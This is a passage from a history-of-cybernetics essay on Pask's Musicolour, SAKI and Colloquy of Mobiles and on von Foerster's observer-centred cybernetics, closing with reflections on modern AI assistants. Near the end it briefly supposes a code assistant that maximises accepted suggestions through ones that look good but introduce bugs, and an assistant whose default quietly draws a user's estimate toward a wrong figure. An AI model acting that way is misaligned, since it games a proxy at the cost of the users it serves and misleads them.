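Musicolour's goal, in the cybernetic sense, was variety, which Pask built into the selection rule. The performer instead wanted lights that suited the mood of her playing. She could influence which settings scored well, but she could not change the scoring criterion.

A homeostat unit stops searching once its needle stays within limits. Musicolour never settled in this way, because the waiting times kept rising even when everyone was pleased. In Ashby's terms, it vetoed every fixed arrangement. Yet Bird and Di Paolo say that the whole system, including the performer, aimed for stability, and that the search for it was an end in itself. Both descriptions can be true if what becomes stable is a pattern of change. In the worked example, no setting lasts longer than ten seconds, but the 20-second cycle repeats as long as the merits stay the same, and a pianist could learn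 to play along with it. Pask came to believe that people who used his machines mainly wanted a stable relationship of this kind.

Nothing was at stake in Musicolour beyond the performance itself. It had no externally set target, unlike SAKI, Pask's machine for teaching key-punching, and no built-in competition between machines, unlike his later *Colloquy of Mobiles*. People could therefore judge its success by different standards. The performer could judge whether the lights fitted the music. Pask looked for complete concentration, even a "hypnotic" state, and a wider repertoire. An audience could reasonably ignore both standards and judge whether the show was good.

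A performer's aim could still conflict with the machine's. If a pianist wants to hold one deep note under a steady blue light for a full minute, the threshold rises to meet the note, the other settings build up waiting time, and the blue light goes out. Unless the pedal can override the rule, practice won't help, because the two aims are as incompatible as the limits of two conflicting homeostat units can be. She loses only a minute of blue light, though, and she can vary the note, put up with the colours or stop playing, as many of the test players did.

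Rosen describes manuscripts from around 1954 in which Pask treated Musicolour as one example of a "transducer", a device that would monitor people as they controlled vehicles or industrial machinery and continually adjust the information they received so that they were neither overloaded nor underoccupied. He expected this to make them more efficient and less tired, and the work more pleasant. His examples of underoccupied workers included secretaries who daydreamed while they typed. Some of them may have preferred to daydream, and a typist whose employer had installed such a device could not have left it as easily as a pianist could leave Musicolour.

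## SAKI, a machine that taught key-punching

SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, trained people to use a Hollerith key punch, which offices used until the 1970s to record data as holes in cards. SAKI's results could be measured in key strokes per hour. Pask, his wife Elizabeth and Robin McKinnon-Wood applied for a British patent on 18 May 1956, while they were still putting on Musicolour shows. The electronics company Solartron filed the American version, Pask's *Apparatus for assisting an operator in performing a skill*, in August 1957 and obtained the patent in May 1961.

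Boredom was a concern with SAKI too. Hack Education, Audrey Watters's history of educational technology, quotes the patent application's account of how a machine can lose an operator's attention. She gets bored if the data comes too slowly or shows too precisely what she has to do, and discouraged if it comes too fast or is too complicated. SAKI was meant to avoid these extremes by timing the operator, much as a private tutor avoids them by watching the pupil.

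### The keyboard and the capacitors

The Hollerith keyboard had twelve keys (0 to 9, X and "top"), and the operator worked it with one hand. A digit took one key and a letter took two. For example, the top key with 1 made an A, and the X key with 1 made a J. Bird and Di Paolo describe the learner facing four exercise lines of 24 characters each and a panel of lights laid out like the keyboard. When a character came up, the lights showed her which key or keys to press.

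At first the characters came slowly and evenly, and the cue lights were bright and stayed on for a long time. SAKI timed the responses with capacitors, components that store electric charge. A capacitor began to charge when the learner made a correct response and stopped when the next item appeared. If the machine allowed three seconds, the capacitor charged for two seconds when she took one, but for only 0.2 when she took 2.8. By the end of the four lines, the charges formed a rough record of her speed on every item.

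SAKI then repeated the line on which she had been slowest on average. The charges controlled valves, which set the time allowed for each item and the brightness and duration of its cue. A high charge led to a shorter time and a weaker cue. The capacitor then also had less time to charge, so she had to respond faster to keep the charge at the same level. If she began to make mistakes, the cue came back and she had more time to respond.

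Pask (1967) describes a later machine for teleprinter operators that had 160 of these analogue memories, enough for five measures of proficiency on each of 32 types of stimulus. The machine reduced its help by delaying the cue, so a learner who already knew the key could press it before the cue arrived.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's teaching machines led every learner through the same small steps. Norman Crowder made two-way communication a requirement in *The "Tutor"*, and his machines used the learner's answer to select the next piece of prepared text. Both men's programs fixed every step or branch in advance. SAKI's exercise lines were also fixed, but it set the pace and prompting of each item based on the learner's own record.

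### An easy key and a hard key

Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician who worked closely with Pask, tried SAKI and said that he soon went straight to the 7 key but kept failing to find the 3. The example below uses these two keys but invented times, and it replaces SAKI's continuous adjustments with steps. If a correct response leaves at least half a second to spare, the machine cuts the time allowed by half a second and turns the cue down one step, from bright to medium, dim and off. After an error, it adds half a second and turns the cue up one step. If a correct response leaves less than half a second, the settings stay the same.

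| Round | Key 7: time allowed, cue | Response | Key 3: time allowed, cue | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 s, bright | 1.5 s | 3.0 s, bright | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2.5 s, medium | 1.2 s | 3.0 s, bright | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 2.0 s, dim | 1.0 s | 2.5 s, medium | error |
| 4 | 1.5 s, off | error | 3.0 s, bright | 2.0 s |
| 5 | 2.0 s, dim | 0.9 s | 2.5 s, medium | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 1.5 s, off | 0.8 s | 2.0 s, dim | 1.7 s |

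The cue light for the 7 goes out after three rounds. The learner then misses the key, gets a dim light back for one round, and after that finds the key from memory. With the 3, she makes a mistake as soon as the light dims, and needs one more round at full brightness before she can manage with a dimmer light. By round 6 she is practising the 7 without help and the 3 with a dim light, in the same exercise. According to Beer, SAKI also presented the difficult characters more often.

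Removing a cue made an error more likely, so progress was uneven, and Bird and Di Paolo report plateaus in the learning curves. Learners could eventually work with all the cues off and the same time limit for every item.

### Why a single difficulty setting failed

In a prototype, Pask had raised or lowered the difficulty of all the items in a line together, according to the learner's average performance. The learner's performance oscillated because the task was alternately too hard and too easy.

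The likely cause is that a learner knows some keys better than others. Suppose she can find the 7 from memory but needs a bright cue light to find the 3. When all the cue lights are bright she gets both right, so her average is good and the machine dims them all. She then misses the 3, her average falls, and the machine brightens them all again. She gets no useful practice on the 7 while the lights are bright, and she can't find the 3 once they are dimmed.

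No single brightness suits both keys, just as no single value could satisfy the incompatible limits of two of Ashby's units. SAKI removed the conflict by adjusting the brightness for each key separately. This worked because a learner can learn the position of one key largely independently of the others. Rhythm and sequences of keys are harder to separate, and Beer wrote that SAKI introduced short runs of digits, and then longer ones, only after the learner knew the single keys.

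Pask distrusted averages across people as well. In a 1958 article that Hack Education quotes, he argued that a difficulty scale averaged over many learners "would almost certainly never apply to a specified individual". Even for one person, he added, what is difficult at one moment may be easy the next.

He turned this into a general design rule: couple two changing systems that can't be measured directly so that they form a stable system that can. A learner's skill keeps changing, so her speed on Monday is a poor guide to her speed on Friday. But if the machine keeps adjusting an item until she can only just manage it, the match between skill and difficulty stays roughly constant, and the machine's setting becomes a measure of her skill. In the example, the settings in round 6 show that she is well ahead on the 7, just as the weights on one side of a balance show the weight on the other.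 For this reason, Pask (1966) recommended the technique for psychological measurement in *A Brief Account of Work on Adaptive Teaching and Measuring Systems*.

### How well it taught

According to Bird and Di Paolo, SAKI could generally bring a novice to expert speed, between 7,000 and 10,000 key depressions an hour, in four to six weeks. The learner had to complete two 35-minute sessions every working day, a total of between 23 and 35 hours. Hack Education reports Pask's figures as 35 minutes a day for four to five weeks to reach 7,000 key depressions an hour, or about 12 to 15 hours of practice. The number of weeks is nearly the same in both accounts, but the hours of practice differ by a factor of about two.

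Beer reported reaching eight keys a second within 45 minutes. That is 28,800 an hour, nearly three times the top expert speed. Bird and Di Paolo suspect that he was only doing single-key exercises, and he can hardly have kept up that speed for long.

The best-known claim about SAKI is that it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent. Pask gave this estimate himself in a 1982 article looking back on 25 years of the machine. He called the figure "slightly arcane" but thought it was, if anything, conservative. Nobody can check it without knowing which other training he was comparing SAKI with and how long that training took.

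There seems to be no controlled comparison of SAKI with ordinary key-punch training. Pask said he worked mainly in the laboratory because it is difficult in industry to isolate a skill, observe one person continually, or compare situations that differ in only a few respects. His laboratory did compare adaptive and non-adaptive teaching of other skills.

One experiment taught speed reading to two groups of 20. For the adaptive group, the machine lengthened or shortened the reading time according to each person's last comprehension scores. For the other group, it cut the time by two seconds per trial regardless of scores, reaching 36 seconds after 16 trials. Pask chose 36 seconds because it was the average time the adaptive group had reached. The adaptive group averaged 33.75 correct responses per session and the other group 27.9. This design is good for testing individual adjustment because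 an easier average final pace can't explain the adaptive group's higher scores.

Another experiment was closer to key-punching. People saw groups of lamps, applied one of two rules to them, and had four seconds to press the right group of buttons. To reach the required standard, they needed an average of 274 trials with a fully adaptive machine, 343 when chance decided which rule they practised, and 371 when the difficulty also rose regardless of their performance. Training with the fully adaptive machine took 26 per cent fewer trials than with the least adaptive one, a reduction slightly below the bottom of Pask's range for SAKI.

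The fastest and slowest learners both used the least adaptive version, needing 130 and 570 trials respectively. With the fully adaptive machine, the range was 150 to 440. This is what one would expect if a preset schedule suits some people and is badly wrong for others. But Pask didn't explain how he assigned people to the groups. He also compared his machine with partly disabled versions of itself, so the experiment can't show that an adaptive machine beats a good human instructor.

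There was little independent evidence. Gaines, who described Pask's card-punch trainer in a review of similar devices, counted only one major experiment in the field, published by Hudson in 1964. Hudson found that training at medium difficulty tended to work better than easier or harder training. This supports the principle behind SAKI, but it doesn't confirm the size of the saving.

### Sales and a larger machine

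Cybernetic Developments bought the rights to SAKI in 1961, and Bird and Di Paolo report that fifty machines were sold or leased. Horwood, in *Does interactivity require multimedia?*, repeats a claim that Solartron sold more than 200. The figures may refer to different batches, but Horwood's is second-hand, and his company distributed a later version of SAKI. Sales are a poor guide to how well the machine taught, because some buyers treated it as a status symbol and were reluctant to train anyone on it.

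Horwood also describes an organisation that tested the later version, a computer program, and judged it unsuitable for teaching touch-typing. The program's own records showed that one evaluator had used it for less than five minutes and the other for less than two. An adaptive program has very little to adapt to in so short a time, so the verdict is almost no evidence of how well it teaches.

SAKI had a more expensive relative called Eucrates. *Teaching Machines*, another of Watters's histories, draws on a 1961 US Air Force survey that classed both as "self-organizing systems". The survey priced SAKI at $3,000 and Eucrates, which it dated to 1956, at $15,000 to $20,000. Most of the Skinner-type machines with a listed price cost less than $200. Time's *Electronic Schoolteacher* describes a machine for teaching routine skills such as typing and operating radar, which Pask and McKinnon-Wood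 exhibited in London under contract with Solartron. It may have been Eucrates, since SAKI taught only keyboard work.

### Who chose the target

The learner and SAKI changed in response to each other, but only the learner's change was meant to last, because she would use her skill in a job. SAKI's record of her was useful only while she practised, and the next learner needed a new one. SAKI therefore meets the definition of mutual adaptation only during a training course.

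SAKI had preset standards for speed and accuracy, which neither the learner nor the adaptive circuit chose. Musicolour had lacked such standards, and Bird and Di Paolo attribute SAKI's to commercial reasons. The learner's responses determined which keys she practised and how long she kept the cues, but she could not set her own target, such as 5,000 key depressions an hour.

Companies presumably bought SAKI to train key-punch operators, but Pask thought that its learners, like Musicolour's performers, mainly wanted a stable relationship with the machine, which he called a "non-numerical payoff". Beer similarly complained later that engineers had seen SAKI as a device for teaching typing, when its real objective was to join the person and the machine in a stable whole.

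A successful trainee's results can't show whether Pask was right about motives, because she ends with both a stable relationship with the machine and a good score. Learners who gave up part of their score are better evidence, and Pask found some in his later experiments. A few people made runs of seemingly deliberate mistakes that changed how the machine taught them, so the difficulty fluctuated instead of rising steadily. With more elaborate machines and certain skills, about 30 per cent of people did this. They told Pask that they "become involved" with the device.

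This partly supports his view. Somebody who only wanted correct answers would not give wrong ones on purpose, unless she expected better teaching to make up for it later. But even then most people did not give wrong answers on purpose, and no job depended on their results in the laboratory. A trainee who needed 7,000 an hour to be hired would have had good reason to care about the number.

The deliberate mistakes also reveal a conflict between Pask's basic teaching rule and a learner who would rather stay at her current level. Under this rule, the machine makes the amount of help, *μ*, as small as it can without letting the rate of correct responses, *θ*, fall, and it may leave *μ* unchanged only while *θ* is rising. So if the learner settles into a steady rate of success with a dim light, the machine has to dim it further. She can bring the light back by missing a few keys on purpose. The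 machine can't distinguish these mistakes from real ones, so its settings stop being a reliable measure of her skill.

Pask could suppress the behaviour by putting a delay or a chance event into the feedback loop, which made it harder for learners to connect their mistakes with the machine's response. In the more elaborate machines this often caused other kinds of instability, so he decided to give learners a legitimate way to state which kind of practice they preferred. In the 1966 design, a novice's preference had no weight, but its weight rose with success until a proficient learner had complete control. In the design Pask described a year later, learners gained control if their earlier proposals had worked well. They lost it once they were fully proficient, because they had stopped learning, and the machine then gave them real-life problems to solve without help.

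Pask reported that these machines taught several skills faster than the simpler adaptive ones, though he gave no figures. Learners could now influence how they practised without faking mistakes, but they still had no say in the standard they were practising for.

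## The Colloquy of Mobiles

Musicolour and SAKI each joined one person to one machine. In the Colloquy of Mobiles, Pask put five machines together and gave them goals that partly conflicted. He built it for *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition curated by Jasia Reichardt at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London from 2 August to 20 October 1968. The machines hung from the ceiling, turned, and exchanged light and sound signals. They ran without human help, but visitors could join in.

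Pask called two of the machines "male" and three "female". The males were narrow boxes, each with a car headlamp in the middle and photocells hanging from it. The theatre designer Yolanda Sonnabend made the females as translucent shells that glowed from inside. In an essay reprinted in *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), Rosen writes that Pask usually described the work as a mating ritual but thought that other interpretations were possible and none was necessary.

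### One encounter

Pask described the machines' behaviour in the plan at the end of his essay on Musicolour. *Less Interference / More Dance!* (Pangaro, 2019) reproduces the relevant pages. Each machine has two drives, O and P, which correspond to orange and puce light. A drive is only a quantity that rises over time and falls after the right kind of encounter.

When a male's O drive is high, it begins to turn and flash its lamp. It swings through 180 degrees on its own axis, while a bar carrying both males turns through a full circle and the females swing back and forth through 90 degrees. The College for Creative Studies' *Replicating 1968*, a guide by the people who later rebuilt the machines, gives these ranges. Eventually the flashes fall on a female's photocell. Their rate identifies the male's drive as O, and the female stores the male's identity and drive in a short-term memory. If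 its own O drive also needs satisfying, the female emits a matching sound. When the male detects this sound, it replaces the flashes with a steady orange beam.

The female now stops turning and tilts a mirror up and down to reflect the beam. The male has one receptor above its lamp and another below. If this male receives orange light on the upper one, the reflection has to land there. When it does, the male makes a sound, the reinforcement signal, and both machines' O drives fall. They then start turning again. If no reinforcement signal comes within a short time, the female resumes its search. Once both its drives are satisfied, the female stops moving.

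A female with no experience moves its mirror haphazardly. One that has received reinforcement for reflecting orange light upwards searches only upwards the next time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mirror has five high positions and five low ones, that only one of the high positions reaches the right receptor, and that the female has time to try six positions. If it tries them in random order without repeating any, it succeeds in 60 per cent of encounters. If it searches only the high positions, it always succeeds within five tries.

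Rosen reports, however, that one male responded to light on its upper sensors and the other to light on its lower ones. A female that applied what it learned from the first male to the second would search the wrong half and fail every time, so it would need to remember what worked with each male, which Pask's plan allowed for.

Whether this counts as lasting change depends on which memory stores it. Pask's plan puts the lesson in a long-term memory, but the College for Creative Studies puts the mirror's angle in a short-term one and describes its use only in the next encounter. Only the female adapts in this part of the design. It adjusts its search to the male, whose receptors stay where they are, much as Ashby's rule stayed the same while he trained the homeostat. Rosen writes that all the mobiles learn to reach satisfaction using as little energy as possible, but doesn't explain what a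 male could change.

### Five requirements

Pask set five requirements for this society of machines. Their goals had to be partly incompatible, so that they would compete, and they had to be unable to reach some goals alone, so that they would have to cooperate. The other three requirements concerned organisation and communication. When he checked the males against this list, he pointed to a hierarchy of sub-goals, communication at several levels in pursuit of them, and a higher-level process that selected the main goal.

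The male's main goal in this encounter is to satisfy its O drive. Its sub-goals are to find a female, confirm that the female's drive matches and get the beam back. The flashes and the answering sound serve the first two sub-goals, and the reinforcement signal marks success in the third. A higher level of control has to decide whether the male pursues O or P.

Pask made cooperation necessary by dividing the equipment between the male and female mobiles. Only the males have a lamp that casts a beam, and only the females have a mirror. A male's receptors respond only to light that comes back to it, so it can't satisfy its drive by itself, however well it searches. A female can't either, because its drive falls only when a male sends a reinforcement signal.

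Neither machine gives anything up by cooperating, since the same event lowers both drives. The exchange of signals at the start also prevents most mismatches. If a male is seeking O and a female needs only P, the female does not answer the flashes, and they part. The machines cannot bargain, for example by satisfying one drive now and the other later, so they cooperate only when their goals already match.

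### Two males on one bar

The two males' goals could conflict because they hung from the same bar. One might need the bar to stay still so that its beam remained on a female, while the other needed it to turn so that it could find one. Rosen confirms that the coupled males competed for chances to cooperate with a female. Since there were three females, the males probably competed more because of the shared bar than because of a shortage of partners.

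In Pask's plan, the rivals use an aggression display to settle which of them moves, and its strength depends on the male's drive. He had not yet worked out the details, but a simple version with invented numbers shows how the contest might work. Suppose that the male with the higher drive wins the bar and finds a partner, which resets its drive to zero, and that both drives then rise by 2 before the next contest.

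| Contest | Male 1's drive | Male 2's drive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | Male 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | Male 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Male 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Male 2 |

From then on the males take turns. The loser's drive rises as it waits, until it wins, much as Musicolour returned to filter settings it had not used for a while. The males can do better than two of Ashby's units with incompatible limits, because their goals clash only at particular moments and both can get what they need over an hour.

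The Colloquy is the main counterexample to the claim that cybernetic models did not allow for goal conflict. Ashby had only touched on conflict, but Pask built it into the design and proposed a way for machines to settle it.

But his proposal covers only conflicts in which each side can wait its turn. If both males needed the bar all the time, an aggression display would repeatedly determine which one failed. The display also leaves both males' goals unchanged, and neither machine can question whether the stronger drive should win.

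Pask chose that rule, and the details he left open would have determined its results. In the example, if male 1's drive rose by 5 between contests and male 2's still rose by 2, male 1 would soon win two contests in every three, though its needs would be no more important than before. The rule also depends on accurate displays, because a male that could display a stronger drive than it had would get the bar more often, just as SAKI's learners could get more help by making mistakes on purpose. Pask could prevent this by wiring the display to the drive, and he could compare two drives because he had built both on the same scale, but nobody can do either with a person and a machine.

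It is also unclear how much of this plan Pask and his colleagues built. Rosen notes that the published flow charts do not fully match the simplified version that went on show. Her account of that version includes the competition but no aggression display. The step-by-step scenario the later builders published has one male and one female, so it gives no rule for a contest either.

### Visitors with torches

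Pask thought "the really interesting issue" was what visitors would do if they could produce signs in the machines' language. He expected them to communicate with the mobiles at first, and then to use the mobiles to make patterns of light and sound they found pleasing. The mobiles could not interpret such patterns, so the visitors would be pursuing a goal that none of the machines had. Pask admitted he did not know whether this would happen.

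In a 1979 talk that Pangaro transcribed, Pask recalled that anybody could hoot at the mobiles or put a hand in front of a beam, and added, "And they did." Visitors also used torches. According to Rosen, this unintentionally interfered with the machines' learning and repeatedly drove males and females apart. In the mobiles' design, if a visitor's torch lit a male's upper receptor while a female's mirror was pointing down, the male could sound the reinforcement signal anyway, and the female would store the wrong lesson.

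Accounts of how much visitors understood differ. In 1982 Pask wrote that visitors had stayed for hours, danced with the mobiles, and formed coalitions with them or with each other. Mark Dowson, who had built the electronics, doubted that the public understood the mobiles well enough to interact with them effectively. He thought nobody could get a clear idea of how the machines interacted just by watching them. Pask himself asked whether visitors had interacted with the mobiles or "merely" acted upon them.

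*Colloquy of Mobiles 2018 Project* (Pangaro and McLeish, 2018) also reports that the work kept visitors for hours, but one of the two books it cites for this is Pask's own from 1982. Pask's figures need some caution too. In *Seeking New Venues*, Pangaro recounts that Pask told him privately that Musicolour really had five filters, and that he had written eight because it was his lucky number. (Five filters with eight settings each would allow 32,768 combinations, far fewer than the homeostat had.) Dowson had less reason to exaggerate the work's success, and his explanation is specific. A newcomer would have had to work out two drives, two kinds of light and several sounds while five machines were turning at once.

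Another exhibit gives some indirect support to Dowson. Edward Ihnatowicz's *Sound-Activated Mobile*, one of the most popular works in the exhibition, had a flower-like head that leaned towards people who spoke, sang or clapped. Its circuits calculated the difference between the sound levels at two microphones. Rosen suggests that this trivial exchange drew visitors in more easily than a conversation with a complicated social system. The Colloquy was also prone to breakdowns, which probably made it harder to engage with.

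The Colloquy was a poor test of conflict between people and machines because visitors had little to lose. Someone who blocked a beam could stop a male from satisfying its drive, but no mobile could deprive the visitor of anything except perhaps a pleasing pattern. Visitors could leave whenever they liked, and they did not compete for the bar, since the plan compared only the males' drives. A factory worker whose pay depended on getting equipment shared with such machines would have needed a better rule than giving it to whichever had the strongest drive.

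### The replica

Pangaro and TJ McLeish, a designer and fabricator, began planning a full-scale replica in November 2017, in time for the work's fiftieth anniversary. They built it with students at the College for Creative Studies in Detroit. The students wrote out the encounters step by step, acted them out and built a one-sixth-scale model.

The builders soon found they could not follow Pask's essay exactly, because he had written it before he built the mobiles. One flow chart reversed "yes" and "no", the drawings put some parts in the wrong positions, and the description of the males' sensor positions was "simply wrong". Pangaro and McLeish used photographs and film from 1968 to make corrections. They did not try to reproduce the original electronics, because Tony Watts, who had handled the electromechanical side, was dead, they could not find Dowson, and the old components would have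 been extremely difficult to replace.

The replica instead uses nine motors, eleven photocells, five microphones and modern controllers, according to Rosen's *The Colloquy of Mobiles*, an entry in the catalogue of the ZKM museum in Karlsruhe. The replica is good evidence that Pask's scheme can work, but weaker evidence of how the 1968 machines behaved, because the students and builders had to decide what the machines should do where the sources were wrong or incomplete.

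The replica was first shown publicly on 24 May 2018, to 75 colleagues, students and donors. The males were still foam-board prototypes and the software was unfinished, according to *Opening Night* (2018). In September McLeish presented the replica to an audience in Detroit, who were given torches and invited to discover the layers of conversation. It went on show at the Centre Pompidou in Paris on 26 February 2020, but the exhibition closed early, in March, because of the pandemic. The replica then entered ZKM's permanent collection, and in December 2021 it was running fully again for the museum's *BioMedia* exhibition, as Pangaro (2021) reports in *It's Alive! Colloquy of Mobiles at ZKM*.

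Pangaro and McLeish had promised to report on visitors' experiences, but the project's published updates contain little about them. Pangaro describes the Paris opening as "rich in energy and interactions" and refers readers to short videos. The College for Creative Studies' *What we learned* covers the builders' own lessons, such as the value of documentation and patience with ambiguity. None of these sources reports how many people joined in, how long they stayed, or whether they understood what the machines were doing. Handing out torches also makes it hard to compare these audiences with visitors who had to work out for themselves that they could take part.

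The rebuilding corrected the record of the machines but did not settle the disagreement between Pask and Dowson about the public. The replica could help settle it because its software could record every signal. The builders could give every visitor a torch, explain the signals to only half of them, and ask everyone to obtain a reinforcement signal from a particular male. If the uninstructed visitors improved with practice and could still obtain the signal a week later, they would have learned the machines' language by taking part, as Pask hoped. If they did no better than people waving torches at random, Dowson was probably right.

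## Von Foerster's case for counting the observer in

Pask, his visitors and the later builders wanted different things from the Colloquy of Mobiles, so a judgment of the work depends on who makes it. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster argued that every description of a system similarly depends on an observer.

By von Foerster's own account, second-order cybernetics was prompted by the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences. In about 1968 she gave a talk to the American Society for Cybernetics on what cybernetic ideas meant for society. Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, recalled that she sent no title and answered neither his letter nor his telegram, so he edited the transcript himself and called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", because she had talked about cybernetics in a cybernetic way. Ranulph Glanville, a younger cybernetician, wrote instead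 in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004) that von Foerster gave Mead both the title and a briefing before she spoke, which would make her much less of an independent source for the idea. Pask published his distinction between two ways of stipulating a purpose in 1969, and Scott dates von Foerster's distinction between first- and second-order cybernetics to 1974.

### The designer's purpose and the user's

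Von Foerster argued against a rule he attributed to Western science, that observers' properties must not enter their descriptions of what they observe. He replied that the abilities to observe and describe are themselves properties of the observer, and that without them there would be no description. His example was a court trying to list the properties that make a picture obscene. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, von Foerster said, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting.

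Pask's distinction applies this idea to purposes. When Ashby trained the homeostat, for example, he stipulated the machine's purpose but left his own out of the description.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that suggests code while people are programming. Its designer stipulates the system's purpose by writing an objective to maximise the share of suggestions that users accept. The designer's own purpose may be to sell subscriptions. One user is a student who wants to learn to program. If she accepts 90 per cent of the suggestions and still can't write anything without them, the assistant has succeeded by the designer's standard and failed by hers, and the two can disagree about what the log shows even if both read it correctly.

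A second-order description would include why the designer chose that objective, perhaps because acceptances are easy to count, and why the student is using the assistant. Von Foerster warned that if people do not stipulate their own purposes, somebody else will do it for them, and they can then excuse themselves by saying they were only obeying orders. An engineer who says he only optimised the number he was given is making the same excuse.

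Von Foerster could see why people like to specify a purpose. Nobody ties a shoelace the same way twice, and a physicist could not compute the movements in advance, but it is easy to say what the result should be. A training objective has the same advantage, because the designer states the end and training finds the means. The drawback, he said, is that people then use the end to justify the means. An assistant trained to get its suggestions accepted could reach that target by ugly means. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), some suggestions look good enough to accept but introduce a bug.

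### Machines with a memory

The student might hope to work out the assistant's rule by watching what it does. In a lecture for the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, reprinted in the same collection, von Foerster (2003) argued that this works for only one kind of machine. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds 2, it will turn 5 into 7 today and in a million years. A non-trivial machine has internal states that change as it operates, so the same input can produce different outputs. Both kinds follow fixed rules, but someone who sees only inputs and outputs will find the second kind much harder to understand. (The printed lecture calls non-trivial machines "analytically determinable". This must be a misprint, because von Foerster goes on to argue the opposite.)

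A box has two buttons, A and B, and a light that shows red or green. If the box has no memory, there are only four possible machines, since each button can give either colour. An observer who presses each button once knows which of the four she has.

With two internal states, the rule needs an entry for each button in each state, or four entries altogether. Each entry specifies one of two colours and one of two next states, which makes four possibilities. There are therefore 4⁴, or 256, possible tables. This is one of them:

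| | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | red, stay in state 1 | green, go to state 2 |
| State 2 | green, stay in state 2 | green, stay in state 2 |

Suppose the box starts in state 1. An observer who presses A fifty times sees red fifty times and may conclude that A always gives red. If she then presses B once, A gives green from that point on. Another observer who presses B first will never see red. She will conclude that the box is trivial and always shows green, and further pressing won't correct her, because her first press moved the box out of state 1 and it can't return.

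Most boxes have no such dead end, but an observer still does not know how many states they have. A box that has shown red a thousand times may contain a counter that changes the colour on the next press. More than one rule therefore fits any finite record of behaviour.

Von Foerster made his case by counting the possible rules for a machine with four letters as inputs and outputs and 24 internal states. He got about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷, too many to check at one per microsecond in the age of the universe. That number overstates the difficulty, because nobody has to check the rules one at a time. The real obstacle is that the state is hidden. An observer who could see the state and set it at will could fill in the machine's table with 96 trials, one for each letter in each state.

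Ashby built a small box to demonstrate the problem. Von Foerster recalled that it had four inputs, four outputs and four states, and that a group of graduate students worked on it all night. In the morning Ashby told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. The method used to count the 256 tables gives 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so Ashby either counted differently or had a more complicated box. In *Anecdotes* (2013), the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby remembered two switches and two lights. Both memories may be right, since two switches have four combined positions and two lights have four combined patterns. According to Umpleby, Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out what the box was doing, although he had built it.

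### Is a language model non-trivial?

Whether a language model is trivial in von Foerster's sense depends on what the observer counts as the input. The model's weights, the numbers set by its training, normally stay fixed during a conversation, so exactly the same text so far produces the same probabilities for the next word. If the observer counts all of that text as the input, the model is trivial, except for the chance involved in choosing a word from those probabilities.

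But someone using a chatbot usually thinks of her latest message as the input. The earlier conversation then acts as an internal state that changes with every exchange, so the same question can get one answer at the start and another an hour later. Under this description, the model is non-trivial. The two descriptions differ only in where the observer draws the model's boundary, which clearly illustrates von Foerster's point.

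A chatbot is in one respect easier to investigate than Ashby's box, because the user can read the conversation and return to the initial state by starting a new one. However, she usually can't see the instructions the company puts before her first message, and she may not know what the product has stored from earlier conversations. The model is also hard to map even if it is treated as trivial, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten items.

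The boundary also affects whether the machine counts as having adapted. If a chatbot picks up a user's vocabulary and loses it when she opens a new conversation, the model has not changed in any lasting way. Storing a note about her changes how the product will respond next time, and retraining the model on her conversations changes how the model will respond.

A person can become more trivial too. Von Foerster joked that schools are "trivialization institutes", in which a child who might have answered "green" to two times three learns to say "six". Children do need to learn arithmetic. But if someone adapts to an assistant by becoming more predictable, the assistant will predict her better even if it has learned nothing, and a designer who measures only accuracy will record this as progress.

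### Settling at 2

Two systems can settle into a stable relationship without either one knowing the other's rule. Von Foerster explained this with eigenbehaviour, the stable pattern that can emerge when a process keeps taking its own output as its next input. In his example, someone enters a positive number into a calculator and keeps pressing the square root key, and the display soon settles at 1. Zero stays at 0 because it is its own square root, but any positive number, however small, moves away from 0 and ends up at 1. Some other processes never settle and never repeat a value.

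The rule "halve it and add one" is easier to analyse. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A value *x* stays the same under this rule only if *x* = *x*/2 + 1, which means that *x* = 2. If *x*′ is the next value, then:

*x*′ − 2 = (*x*/2 + 1) − 2 = (*x* − 2)/2

Each step therefore halves the distance from 2. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains, whatever the starting value.

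Halving a number and adding one is the same as averaging it with 2. Suppose a woman and an assistant are estimating how many hours a job will take. Each time she gives a figure, the assistant replies with the average of that figure and its default of 2 hours, and she adopts the reply as her new figure. If she starts with 10, her estimate falls to 6, 4 and then 3, and continues to approach 2. It would also approach 2 if she started with 100. If the job takes 10 hours, the exchange has led her from a correct estimate to a wrong one.

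Their agreement is stable, but it depends entirely on the assistant's default, because nothing in the loop depends on how long the job takes. She could correct the estimate by doing the job and timing it. A stable pattern can also be bad for the people in it, as some exchanges between chatbots and their users have been. So an investigator who finds that a person and a machine have reached a stable pattern still has to ask what they have settled on and whether anything outside the loop could have corrected it.

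### Increasing the number of choices

Von Foerster's ethical standard was "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He thought some questions can't, even in principle, be decided by a set procedure, so people have to decide them and are responsible for what they decide. He also wanted people to organise themselves by saying "I shall" rather than organise others by saying "Thou shalt". His imperative therefore works best as a rule people adopt for their own conduct. A company that trains an assistant to increase its users' choices is in a different position, because the company decides what counts as a choice.

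The number of choices depends on how someone describes them. A menu with ten pasta dishes offers ten choices to one diner but none to another who can't eat wheat. In another essay, von Foerster argued that the order in a sequence also depends on the language used to describe it. The digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 look random, but they are in alphabetical order when written as English words.

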